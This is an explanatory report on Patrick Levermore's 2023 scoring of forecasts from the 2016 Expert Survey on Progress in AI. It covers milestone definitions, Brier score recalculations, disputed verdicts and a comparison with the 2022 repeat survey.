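# Patrick Levermore's 2023 scoring of the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI

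## The 2016 survey and its 32 milestones

In 2016, machine learning researchers forecast when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, from folding laundry to matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition. Patrick Levermore, then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, checked those forecasts six and a half years later in a blog post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023). He judged that AI had managed 10 of the 32 tasks, close to the roughly 9 the forecasts implied, and that the researchers had forecast fairly well.

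The forecasts come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, ran it with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. They wrote to 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) answered between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The team compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017). The respondents had fewer citations on average (about 2,740 against 4,530) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1). The team thought these differences were small, and the respondents included many highly cited researchers.

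The survey's main subject was "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, respondents gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years. Nobody could score that forecast in 2023, but respondents expected many of the 32 milestones (which the survey calls "narrow tasks") to be reached within a decade. Grace and colleagues noted that these would in time give some evidence of how reliable the experts were.

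Each respondent saw four of the 32 milestones, picked at random. Of the 1,200 answers, StarCraft received the fewest, 24, and working out the physical laws of a virtual world received the most, 52. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods explains that showing each person only some of the questions makes room for more questions, and that the smaller groups are still unbiased samples of the respondents. But the groups are small, and the ones Levermore scored are smaller still, because the survey had two versions of the milestone question and he scored the answers to only one. His figure for StarCraft is probably based on about a dozen people's answers. He therefore measured the combined accuracy of many small, overlapping groups of experts.

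### What "feasible" means

Respondents estimated when each milestone would be feasible, rather than when it would happen. According to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, a copy of the questionnaire, a task counts as feasible when at least one of the "best resourced labs" could get it working in under a year if it chose to. Respondents were told to ignore whether any lab would choose to.

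Asking about feasibility makes sense because researchers know more about what is technically possible than about what a company will want to spend money on. But it makes the forecasts hard to check. A task was clearly feasible if a lab has done it, but if no lab has, it may have been too hard, or nobody with enough money may have tried. A large lab may not want to spend a year on a robot that folds shirts, so the lack of such a robot is weak evidence that the lab couldn't have built one. A small team's failed attempt is also weak evidence, because it doesn't show what the best-resourced labs could do.

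Levermore dealt with this by counting only what labs had publicly achieved and allowing them the year of building time included in the definition. Since 6.5 years had passed, he treated a forecast as due if its date fell within 5.5 years of the survey, and this report uses the same cut-off. He acknowledged that his count of milestones met was probably too low as a result, and suggested that future surveys would be easier to score if they asked what will have happened.

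### The conditions behind the labels

Each milestone also has its own conditions. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the main page of results, gives them in full. Whether a milestone has been met can depend heavily on clauses that the short labels leave out.

Take StarCraft II, a fast strategy game in which players can't see most of what their enemies are doing. The milestone is to beat the best human players at least half the time, given a video of the screen. A program that receives the positions of its units as data from the game's own software has not met that condition, however well it plays. Oddly, the clause about video is missing from the table of milestones in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, where the sentence breaks off after "at least 50". (The likely culprit is the percent sign. LaTeX, the typesetting system that most computer scientists use,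 ignores anything that follows an unmarked percent sign on a line.)

The sorting milestone, as described to respondents, required a system to *learn* to sort, not just to sort long lists as ordinary software has done for decades. It had to do so efficiently, on lists much longer than any in its training, and without being told the form of the solution. The survey mentions one kind of neural network that could already sort such lists in 2016, but only after training on step-by-step records of a sorting program, which reveal much of the solution.

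The Python milestone requires a system to write concise, efficient, readable code for simple algorithms like quicksort, a standard sorting method. All it has to go on is a specification that defines when a list is sorted, plus a few examples of quicksort at work. Asking a chatbot to "write me a quicksort function" is a different and quite possibly easier task, because many published solutions can be found under that name.

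The essay milestone requires a system to write an essay for a high-school history class that would earn high grades and get past plagiarism detectors. The Angry Birds milestone requires it to do better than the best human players on new levels of the game, in which the player knocks down towers of blocks with a catapult. Some of the later disputes about Levermore's verdicts are about wording like this.

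### Two ways of asking

Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities question). The rest estimated the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years question). The 2017 paper gives the middle date as 25 years, but the questionnaire has 20. Both sets of answers give three points on a curve of probability rising over time, so someone with a settled view should give answers that fit the same curve whichever question they get.

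In practice, the two kinds of question got very different answers. For composing a song good enough to reach the US Top 40 within 10 years, the median answer was a 50% chance on the fixed-probabilities question but 27.5% on the fixed-years question. The gap was larger for the high-school essay, where respondents to the fixed-probabilities question gave a 50% chance within 7 years and respondents to the fixed-years question gave only 25% within 10.

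AI Impacts says that people "consistently" give later forecasts when they have to supply the probability instead of the date. The effect is certainly robust for the question about high-level machine intelligence. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found it again when they repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. In 2023, the fixed-years question put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while the fixed-probabilities question put it 17 years away.

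For the milestones, though, "consistently" is too strong. Levermore made this objection after checking ten of them. He found that the fixed-years question gave a later forecast in five cases, the same forecast in three and an earlier one in two. He seems to have misclassified one of the five as later. For transcribing speech, respondents gave 10 years as the 50% date, but the fixed-years question produced a 65% chance within 10 years, which is an earlier forecast. Correcting this strengthens his objection. Fifteen milestones had a 50% date of exactly 10 years, so they can be compared directly with the fixed-years answers for 10 years. The fixed-years median is below 50% for seven of them, exactly 50% for five and above 50% for three. The fixed-years question therefore tends to give later dates, but there are many exceptions, and some of the scatter must be noise because so few people answered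 each question.

Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting research on which of the two questions gives more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the answers to both. Levermore used only the fixed-probabilities answers, because the earliest date in the other question, 2026, was still three years away when he wrote.

### Two sets of medians

There are therefore two sets of figures that people call the survey's median forecasts, and they measure different things.

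The results page lists the raw median for each milestone and question type, which is the middle answer among the people who got that question. Levermore used the raw fixed-probabilities medians.

The 2017 paper gives a single merged date for each milestone. To produce it, Grace and colleagues first fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points (the cumulative curve of a gamma distribution, by least squares). They then averaged the curves of everybody who had answered about that milestone, whichever question they got, and took the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%. Their table also labels this year the "median", but it is the median of an averaged distribution and may not be near the middle respondent's answer.

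The raw fixed-probabilities median and the merged date can differ widely. One milestone is to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players have played. (The survey's rough figure is 50,000 games for the champion Lee Sedol, against a hundred million for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program.) The raw median for this milestone is 8.5 years and the merged date is 17.6. The merged date is later because the fixed-years respondents gave the milestone a 10% chance within 10 years, 25% within 20 and 60% within 50. Going by the medians, the respondents who named dates gave it roughly an 85% chance within 17 or 18 years, and those who named probabilities gave it about 20%, which averages to close to 50%. This reconstruction is rough, since the paper averages individual curves and not medians, but it agrees with the merged date.

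The table below compares the figures for twelve milestones, in order of the merged date.

| Milestone | 50% date, raw fixed-probabilities median (years) | Chance within 10 years, raw fixed-years median | 50% date, merged (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | 4 | 90% | 3 |
| World Series of Poker | 3 | 70% | 3.6 |
| Fold laundry | 5.5 | 55% | 5.6 |
| StarCraft II | 5 | 70% | 6 |
| Learn to sort long lists | 5 | 50% | 6.2 |
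| Half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 5 | 40% | 6.6 |
| Answer factoid questions | 5 | 50% | 7.2 |
| Group images of unseen objects | 4.5 | 50% | 7.4 |
| Python code for simple algorithms | 10 | 50% | 8.2 |
| High-school essay | 7 | 25% | 9.6 |
| Top 40 song | 10 | 27.5% | 11.4 |
| Go with human-scale training | 8.5 | 10% | 17.6 |

The merged date is later than the raw fixed-probabilities median for 20 of the 32 milestones, earlier for 10 (including Python), and the same for 2.

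This matters for the scoring because many of the near-term forecasts are close to the cut-off. By the raw fixed-probabilities medians, eight milestones (the first eight rows of the table) reach a 50% chance within 5.5 years. By the merged dates, only Angry Birds and poker do, and laundry misses by a tenth of a year. Someone who checked the 2017 paper in early 2023 to see what should have happened by then would have found much more cautious forecasts than the ones Levermore scored.

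The spread is just as wide at ten years. The fixed-probabilities medians give 28 of the 32 milestones at least a 50% chance of happening within ten years, compared with 20 for the merged dates and 16 for the fixed-years medians. Anyone judging whether the researchers expected too much or too little therefore has to specify which forecast they mean.

### Brier scores and calibration

Levermore's measure of accuracy was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster stated and what happened. An event that happens counts as 1 and an event that doesn't counts as 0. For $N$ forecasts with probabilities $p_i$ and outcomes $o_i$, the score is

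$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

and lower is better, with 0 for perfect foresight and 1 for being certain and wrong every time.

Suppose there are two milestones, poker and laundry, and that by the cut-off AI has managed poker but not laundry. A forecaster who said 90% for poker and 10% for laundry is off by 0.1 each time, and scores $(0.1^2+0.1^2)/2=0.01$. A forecaster who said 10% for poker and 90% for laundry scores $(0.9^2+0.9^2)/2=0.81$. Because the errors are squared, a confident miss adds 81 times as much to the score as a confident hit. A forecaster who said 50% for both scores $(0.5^2+0.5^2)/2=0.25$.

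A forecaster is well calibrated if things they call 50% likely happen about half the time, things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time, and so on. In the example, the forecaster who said 50% twice is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one of the two milestones happened, but the forecast doesn't help predict which one. The Brier score improves both when a forecaster's probabilities match the frequencies and when the forecaster can tell likely milestones from unlikely ones.

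Levermore gave two reference points for his figure of 0.21. Forecasting 50% every time yields 0.25, because every squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.25. Picking each probability at random between 0% and 100% yields 0.33 on average. (If the event doesn't happen, the expected squared gap is $\int_0^1 p^2\,dp=1/3$, and by symmetry it is the same if the event does happen.) Random forecasts do worse than a constant 50% because a confident miss raises the average more than an equally confident hit lowers it.

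## How Levermore scored the forecasts in 2023

Levermore (2023) did the scoring himself and had no part in running the survey. AI Impacts republished his post on its site, and one of its researchers, Zach Stein-Perlman, commented on a draft. Levermore called the piece a blog post rather than a research report, and warned that he had written it quickly and checked it less carefully than Rethink Priorities usually would. Recalculating his figures from his table gives the same results for all but a few.

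### Which forecasts were due

Levermore compared what respondents expected within 5.5 years with what labs had publicly achieved by February 2023, a year after that period ended. This gave labs an extra year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT (November 2022).

Moving the cut-off by a few months would change how many of the forecasts count. For 13 of the 32 milestones, the median respondent put the 10% date at exactly five years, so these forecasts only just count as having reached 10%. The 50% date for laundry and the 90% date for poker are both exactly 5.5 years.

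Levermore needed a single probability that each milestone would be met within 5.5 years, but respondents had only given dates for 10%, 50% and 90%. He rounded down to the highest of these probabilities whose date fell within the 5.5 years. For example, respondents gave translation a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 7, so he scored it as 10%. If even the 10% date was more than 5.5 years out, he rounded up to 10%.

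The table shows the dates in years after the survey, the probability that this rule produces, and his verdict. His dates match those on AI Impacts' results page for all 32 milestones. Some of his labels are misleading, so the ones here follow the survey's wording. (He has "Generate video from a photograph", for instance, but the task is to take a short video of a scene and produce a realistic video of it from a substantially different angle.)

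| Milestone | 10% | 50% | 90% | Scored as | Met by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Series of Poker | 1 | 3 | 5.5 | 90% | Yes |
| Angry Birds | 2 | 4 | 6 | 50% | No |
| Group images of unseen objects | 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 50% | Yes |
| StarCraft II | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50% | No |
| Half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50% | No |
| Learn to sort long lists | 3 | 5 | 10 | 50% | Yes |
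| Answer factoid questions | 3 | 5 | 10 | 50% | Yes |
| Fold laundry | 2 | 5.5 | 10 | 50% | No |
| Telephone banking | 3 | 6 | 10 | 10% | No |
| High-school essay | 2 | 7 | 15 | 10% | No |
| Translate like an untrained bilingual | 3 | 7 | 15 | 10% | No |
| Recognise an object from one labelled image | 4.5 | 8 | 20 | 10% | No |
| Go with human-scale training | 3.5 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 10% | No |
| Python code for simple algorithms | 3 | 10 | 20 | 10% | Yes |
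| Answer questions without definite answers | 4 | 10 | 17.5 | 10% | Yes |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10% | Yes |
| Explain moves in computer games | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10% | Yes |
| Video of a scene from a new angle | 5 | 10 | 20 | 10% | Yes |
| Transcribe speech | 5 | 10 | 20 | 10% | Yes |
| Translate speech, learning from subtitled films | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10% | No |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10% | No |
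| Random computer game after 10 minutes' play | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10% | No |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10% | No |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10% | No |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 5 | 10 | 20 | 10% | No |
| Top 40 song | 5 | 10 | 20 | 10% | No |
| Song that passes for a particular artist's | 5 | 10 | 20 | 10% | No |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 5 | 10 | 20 | 10% | No |
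| Translate a newly discovered language | 10 | 20 | 50 | 10% | No |
| Best-selling novel or short story | 10 | 30 | 50 | 10% | No |
| Putnam competition | 15 | 35 | 55 | 10% | No |
| Find and prove publishable theorems | 10 | 50 | 90 | 10% | No |

Levermore judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. The interval extends further above 10 than below it, which fits his view that counting only public achievements underestimates the total.

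To work out how many milestones the respondents had expected to be met by the cut-off, Levermore estimated each one's probability at that date by eye. He put four milestones at 5%, fourteen at 15%, six at 30%, five at 55%, two at 80% and one at 90%. These add up to 9.35, which he reported as about 9. He also gave a range of 6 to 17, which matches the totals from using the lowest and highest probabilities each forecast allows.

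Levermore's total of about 9 doesn't depend much on estimating by eye. The probability at 5.5 years can also be calculated by drawing a straight line between each pair of neighbouring dates, starting from 0% at the time of the survey. For translation, 5.5 years is five-eighths of the way from the 10% date to the 50% date, which gives 35%. The 32 probabilities calculated this way add up to 9.2.

### Early and late arrivals

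A total can be correct even if the individual forecasts are wrong, so it helps to compare each verdict with the milestone's 50% date.

- **Early:** AI met six milestones whose 50% date was still in the future. These were video from a new angle, transcription, Python, open-ended questions, questions without definite answers, and explaining game moves. All six had a 50% date of 10 years, or 2026.
- **On time:** four milestones were due and AI had met them: grouping images, sorting, factoid questions and poker.
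- **Late:** four were due but AI had not met them: StarCraft, Angry Birds, Atari after 20 minutes' play, and laundry.
- **Neither due nor met:** the other 18.

A milestone can arrive early without the forecast being mistaken. Someone who gives 20 milestones a 20% chance each should expect about four of them to happen. Calibration depends on how often the milestones in each probability band happened. The expected numbers in the next table come from the straight-line method.

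| Chance by the cut-off | Milestones | Expected | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 3.9 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 4.2 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The total was close to the expected number partly because AI met about two more of the 10–49% milestones than expected and about one fewer of the 50–89% milestones. Neither gap is large enough to show that the respondents were badly calibrated. If 20 independent events each have a 20% chance, four are expected, but six or more will happen about one time in five. A badly calibrated group could also easily have produced results like these, because each band had so few milestones. Levermore drew a calibration curve and warned that it had only seven data points at the 50% mark and one at 90%.

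Levermore saw a pattern by subject, with AI progressing faster than forecast in text generation and coding and slower than forecast in game playing and robotics. The pattern in text and coding is fairly well supported, since four of the six early milestones involve writing text or code. Three of the four late milestones are games, although poker is also a game and was on time. The evidence on robotics is thin, because laundry was the only robotics milestone due by the cut-off. It is also hard to tell slow progress in games and robotics from lack of interest.

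### Reworking the Brier score

Levermore's headline score of 0.21 follows directly from the table. Under his rounding rule, 24 milestones have a forecast of 10%. AI had not met 18 of these, which adds $0.1^2=0.01$ each, and had met six, which adds $0.9^2=0.81$ each. The seven forecasts of 50% add 0.25 each whatever happened, and poker, at 90%, adds 0.01. So the score is

$$\frac{18(0.01)+6(0.81)+7(0.25)+0.01}{32}=\frac{6.80}{32}\approx 0.21$$

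The six early milestones contribute 4.86 of the 6.80, or 71%. The four late ones contribute 1.00, because a forecast of 50% adds 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The score therefore depends mostly on how many of the milestones at 10% happened. If Levermore had judged one more of these as met, the score would have risen by 0.80/32, or 0.025.

Levermore's rounding hardly affects the headline score, which is 0.2125 with rounding and slightly worse, at 0.216, with straight-line probabilities. He thought the rounding was unfair to the experts because it ignores how far a forecast has moved towards its next stated probability. In a slightly garbled footnote, he seems to estimate that his shortcuts added 5–10% to the score. But the gains and losses from using straight-line probabilities nearly cancel. They help the experts on Python (up from 10% to 24%) and grouping images (50% to 70%), both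 of which AI had met. They hurt the experts on telephone banking (10% to 43%), the essay (10% to 38%) and Angry Birds (50% to 80%), none of which AI had met.

The choice of cut-off matters a bit more. Without the one-year allowance for building time, the cut-off would be 6.5 years and the score would be 0.23.

### What if the forecasts had been later or sooner?

No other group had forecast the same milestones, so Levermore created alternative forecasts for comparison by multiplying or dividing all the experts' dates by 1.2 and by 1.5. The experts' own dates scored best. The next table compares his published scores with three recalculations: one that follows the rounding rule he described, one that counts a forecast as 0% until its 10% date, and one that uses straight lines and stays at 90% after the 90% date.

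| Dates | Published | Rounding as described | 0% before the 10% date | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| As forecast | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

(The summary of his post has 0.26 for dates 1.5 times later, and the body has 0.27.)

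Levermore's "later" scores can be reproduced only with the 0% rule, so he probably used it, although he described a different one. The rule makes a large difference because 13 milestones have a 10% date of five years. Delaying those dates by a factor of 1.2 moves them past the cut-off, so the forecasts drop from 10% to 0%. AI met four of the 13 milestones, and the penalty for each of those is 1 with a 0% forecast, compared with 0.81 with a 10% forecast.

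Neither rule reproduces the "sooner" scores of 0.24 and 0.29. The gap is small for the factor of 1.2, but for the factor of 1.5 both rules give 0.25 instead of 0.29. Levermore did the calculations in a spreadsheet, which may explain the difference.

He concluded that readers should trust the experts' unresolved forecasts slightly more, and should be more doubtful of estimates that differ from them by more than a factor of 1.5. The recalculated scores also support this, but less strongly. With straight lines, moving every date by a factor of 1.2 in either direction changes the score by less than 0.01. Moving them by a factor of 1.5 worsens the score by about 0.015 if the dates become later and 0.03 if they become earlier, compared with 0.06 and 0.08 in his published figures. The experts seem to have been about right on the overall pace, but 32 milestones are too few to determine that pace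 to within 20%.

### Did the experts know which milestones would come first?

A score of 0.21 looks respectable next to the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But 0.25 is easy to beat when fewer than a third of the milestones happened. If a forecaster gives every milestone the same probability $q$, the score is

$$0.215+(q-0.3125)^2$$

where 0.3125 is the base rate, 10 out of 32. Any $q$ between 12.5% and 50% beats 0.25. Saying 31% every time scores 0.215, almost the same as the experts, and requires no opinion about whether poker is easier than the Putnam. Levermore didn't make this comparison.

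The difference looks just as small on a more readable scale. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds point out in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that Brier scores are hard to interpret because they are in units of squared probability. They take the square root of the score, subtract it from 1 and express the result as a percentage, so that always forecasting 50% scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%. On this scale, the experts score 53.9% and the base rate scores 53.6%.

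Nobody knew the base rate in 2016, so it may be fairer to compare the experts' forecasts with their own average. Their straight-line forecasts average about 29% per milestone, and giving every milestone that probability scores about 0.216, the same as the individual forecasts. Their rounded forecasts average 21%, and giving every milestone that probability scores 0.225, slightly worse than the individual forecasts' 0.213.

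Levermore tested the same thing in a different way by shuffling the forecasts, so that each milestone received another milestone's dates. The score got much worse, at 0.31. He took this as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas of AI would move fastest. However, he shuffled the forecasts only once, and that shuffle happened to score unusually badly.

Under the rounding rule he described, the probability of each score a shuffle could get can be calculated. Each shuffle deals out 24 forecasts of 10%, seven of 50% and one of 90% among 32 milestones, ten of which AI met. A shuffle gets one point for each 50% forecast that lands on one of those ten, and two points if the 90% forecast does. A shuffle with no points scores 0.3375, and each point lowers the score by 0.025. The experts' forecasts get five points, one each for grouping images, sorting and factoid questions, and two for poker.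 Levermore's shuffle scored 0.31, which is one point, and about one shuffle in six does that badly or worse. The average shuffle scores 0.27.

About one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the experts, and about one in 36 does better. Ties are common because so few different scores are possible. This is weak evidence that the experts could tell which milestones would come first. The comparison is slightly unfair to them, because rounding up to 10% hides that AI had met none of the four milestones they thought most distant. But that result is not very impressive, since AI had not met 22 of the 32 milestones, and four picked at random would all be unmet about one time in five.

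The experts scored 0.21, better than the average of 0.27 when their probabilities were shuffled among the milestones, but they only matched the score from giving every milestone the base rate of 31%. Varying the probabilities scores better than a constant 31% if the high ones go to the right milestones, and worse otherwise. The experts knew roughly enough to offset the penalty for varying them.

### What Levermore concluded

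Levermore drew modest conclusions, writing that the results meant "Maybe not a huge amount at this point." He thought people who had been sceptical of the experts should move slightly towards the experts' timelines. But he had found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over short periods also forecast well over long ones, so he was cautious about applying the results to high-level machine intelligence. He expected to have about twice the data within another five years, including a good test of the 50% forecasts.

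He also wanted forecasts of the same events from other groups, such as professional forecasters, political pundits and technical experts, to compare their accuracy. He suggested that the average member of the effective altruism movement, the main audience of the EA Forum, might do better than the average AI expert, and proposed collecting members' forecasts so that somebody could check in ten years.

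## Disputed judgements and the repeat surveys

Levermore changed two of his verdicts on 3 March 2023, two days after publishing *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had been working on a similar project and listed his disagreements in a comment on the EA Forum. In response, Levermore changed StarCraft from met to not met, and explaining game moves from not met to met. The number of milestones judged met stayed at 10, but the experts' Brier score rose from 0.19 to 0.21. AI Impacts updated the copy on its website but not the one on its Substack, which still gives 0.19.

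Changing two verdicts raises the score only from 0.19 to 0.21, but it removes much of the evidence that the experts knew which milestones would come first. At 0.19, the experts beat the base rate, and only about one in 36 random shuffles of their forecasts would have done as well, compared with one in nine at 0.21.

The StarCraft verdict depends on what "the best human players" means. AlphaStar, a program made by DeepMind, beat professionals in 2019. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, put it in the top 0.15% of players on the European server, which is roughly the top 1,000. Alexander objected that it hadn't beaten the champions, and Levermore agreed that the milestone probably meant the very best. Another commenter thought either verdict was reasonable. DeepMind had limited how fast AlphaStar could act, and a lab could presumably have removed the limit and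 trained another system to read the screen. But that is an argument that the milestone was feasible, and Levermore was counting achievements. The same commenter noted that AlphaStar didn't take the pixels on the screen as its input, so it missed the condition about video whoever its opponents were. (Zhang and colleagues describe it as using video, which seems to be a mistake.)

The evidence for explaining game moves is weaker. Alexander had played part of a game of chess with ChatGPT, which explained its moves well until it started making impossible ones. Levermore then played Scrabble with it. He also asked it to imagine watching Agent57, DeepMind's Atari program, play a game for ten seconds and to describe what Agent57 was doing and why. The answer left him "just about convinced", although ChatGPT was explaining an imaginary game rather than moves a machine had really made. In Levermore's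 favour, the milestone only requires an explanation that "feels concise and complete to a layman", so the explanation doesn't have to be true.

### Disputes about wording

Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts initially thought AI had met neither the sorting milestone nor the Python one, because the survey limited what the system could be given.

In the Python milestone, the system is given "only" a specification and some examples, but Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, had trained on public code that includes many copies of quicksort. Levermore replied that "given" refers to what the system receives with the task, since otherwise the wording would have been "trained only on". He pointed out that the StarCraft milestone gives the system a video of the screen, and nobody takes this to mean that it can't train on anything else.

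The full wording of the milestones, which Grace and colleagues reprint, supports both readings. The Go milestone explicitly restricts training ("training only on as many games"), which supports Levermore's reading. But the sorting milestone requires the system to learn "without being given the form of the solution", and the note beneath it makes clear that this covers training data. Under that reading, Codex had been given far too much in its training data to meet the milestone.

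Stein-Perlman felt strongly that language models don't count for sorting, for much the same reason. Levermore's evidence, though, was a published algorithm rather than a language model, and Stein-Perlman deferred to him after reading a draft. The algorithm sorted up to a billion numbers, on average 3.38 times as fast as a standard C++ routine. It learns how the numbers are distributed, uses this to estimate where each one belongs, and then runs an ordinary sorting method to correct the errors. This evidence is questionable because people designed that procedure, so the system didn't learn to sort without being given the form of the solution.

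A third disputed milestone is beating professional testers at all Atari games. Zhang and colleagues judged that it was met in March 2020, when DeepMind published Agent57's results, but Levermore judged that it had not been met. Agent57 beat the human benchmark on a standard set of 57 games, while the milestone covers all Atari games.

### Disputes about evidence

For transcription, Alexander first thought the milestone required AI to match the best human transcribers, but changed his mind when Levermore pointed out that it only had to match a typical person. Levermore reasoned that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, was probably at least that good, because OpenAI had found it to be close to professional transcribers in English. But the milestone specifies a noisy environment and a variety of accents. A commenter who tried Whisper on a recording like that thought it did worse than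 a typical person would, although it was excellent on clear speech.

Both sides had little evidence on translation. The milestone requires AI to translate most types of text, in most popular languages, about as well as someone who is fluent in both languages but has no skill at translating. After a few quick tests, Alexander thought ChatGPT met this standard. Levermore asked three bilingual friends, who all thought they were better than AI at translating web pages. He called this "questionable anecdata". He also knew of an organisation that still paid bilingual students with no training in translation to translate between English and Chinese. This is more relevant because the milestone compares AI with people like those students, but he acknowledged that businesses might just be slow to change. Alexander remained least sure about the translation verdict.

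The judgement on the high-school essay surprised more people. Alexander thought that writing such essays was a central use of ChatGPT. Levermore expected that if ChatGPT could earn high marks, somebody would have handed in an essay written entirely by it and said so publicly. He found only weaker results. For example, one teacher gave two of its history essays 9 out of 20 or lower. A LessWrong commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* had ChatGPT answer the survey's example question, about whaling and the industrial revolution. The commenter's friend, who taught history, gave the essay 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high grade.

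After a commenter linked to essays written by Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Levermore agreed that it met the milestone. He kept his verdict because he thought Microsoft had released the chatbot after his February deadline, though Microsoft had in fact opened a limited preview on 7 February. He also said it would be reasonable to count the chatbot, since OpenAI had obviously built the underlying model before the deadline.

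### Too hard, or never tried?

Of the milestones AI missed, the experts had been most confident about Angry Birds, giving it a 90% chance of being feasible within six years. Levermore thought AI hadn't met it mostly because no lab had seriously tried. Another commenter joked that a researcher at a serious company who solved it might be fired for wasting time.

There is some evidence that playing Angry Birds was also hard for AI systems. Researchers have held an annual competition in the game for these systems, and according to Zhang and colleagues, academic labs with little computing power have won it in most years. That fits Levermore's explanation, but the organisers suspected that the task was not yet feasible, because deep learning is poorly suited to it when the system has only video to work from.

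After less than 15 minutes' thought, Levermore roughly estimated a 40–50% chance that the top labs would have achieved two of the following four tasks if they had started on them a year earlier: Angry Birds, laundry, half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play, and Go with human-scale training.

### How much the verdicts matter

If a milestone has a forecast of $p$, changing its verdict from not met to met changes the Brier score by

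$$\frac{(1-p)^2-p^2}{32}=\frac{1-2p}{32}$$

This is 0.025 for a forecast of 10% and zero for a forecast of 50%. The next table applies this calculation to each disputed verdict, starting from 0.2125.

| Milestone | Levermore's verdict | Scored as | Score if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain moves in computer games | Met | 10% | 0.19 |
| Python code for simple algorithms | Met | 10% | 0.19 |
| Transcribe speech | Met | 10% | 0.19 |
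| Translate like an untrained bilingual | Not met | 10% | 0.24 |
| High-school essay | Not met | 10% | 0.24 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | Not met | 10% | 0.24 |
| Learn to sort long lists | Met | 50% | 0.21 |
| StarCraft II | Not met | 50% | 0.21 |
| Angry Birds | Not met | 50% | 0.21 |

Changing only the essay's verdict to met would raise the base rate to 11 out of 32, which would score 0.23, and the experts would do slightly worse than that. Reversing the first three verdicts together lowers the experts' score to 0.14, and reversing the next three raises it to 0.29, which is worse than saying 50% every time.

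Levermore's interval of 7 to 15 milestones met allows an even wider range of scores. If he wrongly counted three milestones as met, the corrected score would be 0.14 if all three had forecasts of 10%, but would stay at 0.21 if all three had forecasts of 50%. If AI had met five more milestones than he counted, the score would be between 0.24 and 0.34. One therefore can't tell much about the score from the number of milestones met without knowing which ones they were.

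The zeros in this calculation result partly from rounding. Linear interpolation between the experts' dates gives Angry Birds an 80% chance by the cut-off, and counting it as met would improve the score by about 0.02. If Levermore was right that labs could have done the task, his method gave the experts no credit for their confidence.

### The 2022 survey

Later in 2023, Alexander compared the 2016 survey with a 2022 repeat in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article for the magazine *Asterisk*. He counted the same ten milestones as Levermore, plus the essay. By his count, the 2016 experts' 50% dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six, so they had no consistent bias. But the dates in his table make eight too early, one by only half a year. He found the experts' accuracy "mind-boggling" and wrote that he would be in awe of them if not for the second survey.

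AI Impacts repeated the survey between June and August 2022, using the same wording for the same milestones. The 738 respondents had published at the same two conferences, and about 6% of them had also answered in 2016. Alexander found that nine milestones came earlier than their 50% dates and none came later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening that early.

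The 2022 respondents gave future dates for some milestones that AI had already reached. They expected AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but Pluribus, a poker program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, had beaten top professionals in 2019. They also expected AI to be able to group images and write simple Python code in 2025, while Alexander dates both to 2021.

The count of nine to none looks more lopsided than it should, because no milestone could have been late when Alexander was writing in 2023. The earliest 50% date in the 2022 survey was 2024, for Angry Birds. But in his table for the 2022 survey, Alexander marks transcription and video from a new angle as not yet met, although in his table for the 2016 survey he dates them to 2022 and 2021 respectively. Counting them as met makes it eleven to none. The better evidence against the respondents is the eight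 milestones to which they had given less than a 10% chance.

Alexander also found a correlation of only 0.1–0.2 between how soon the 2022 respondents expected each milestone and whether AI met it. The 2016 respondents may not have done much better, since the correlation between Levermore's rounded probabilities and his verdicts is about 0.29. Alexander may have calculated his figure differently, and with 32 milestones a gap of this size could easily be chance.

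### Were they trick questions?

A few respondents answered zero years, but others may have found it so odd to see poker on a list of future achievements that they assumed the question referred to something harder than what Pluribus had done.

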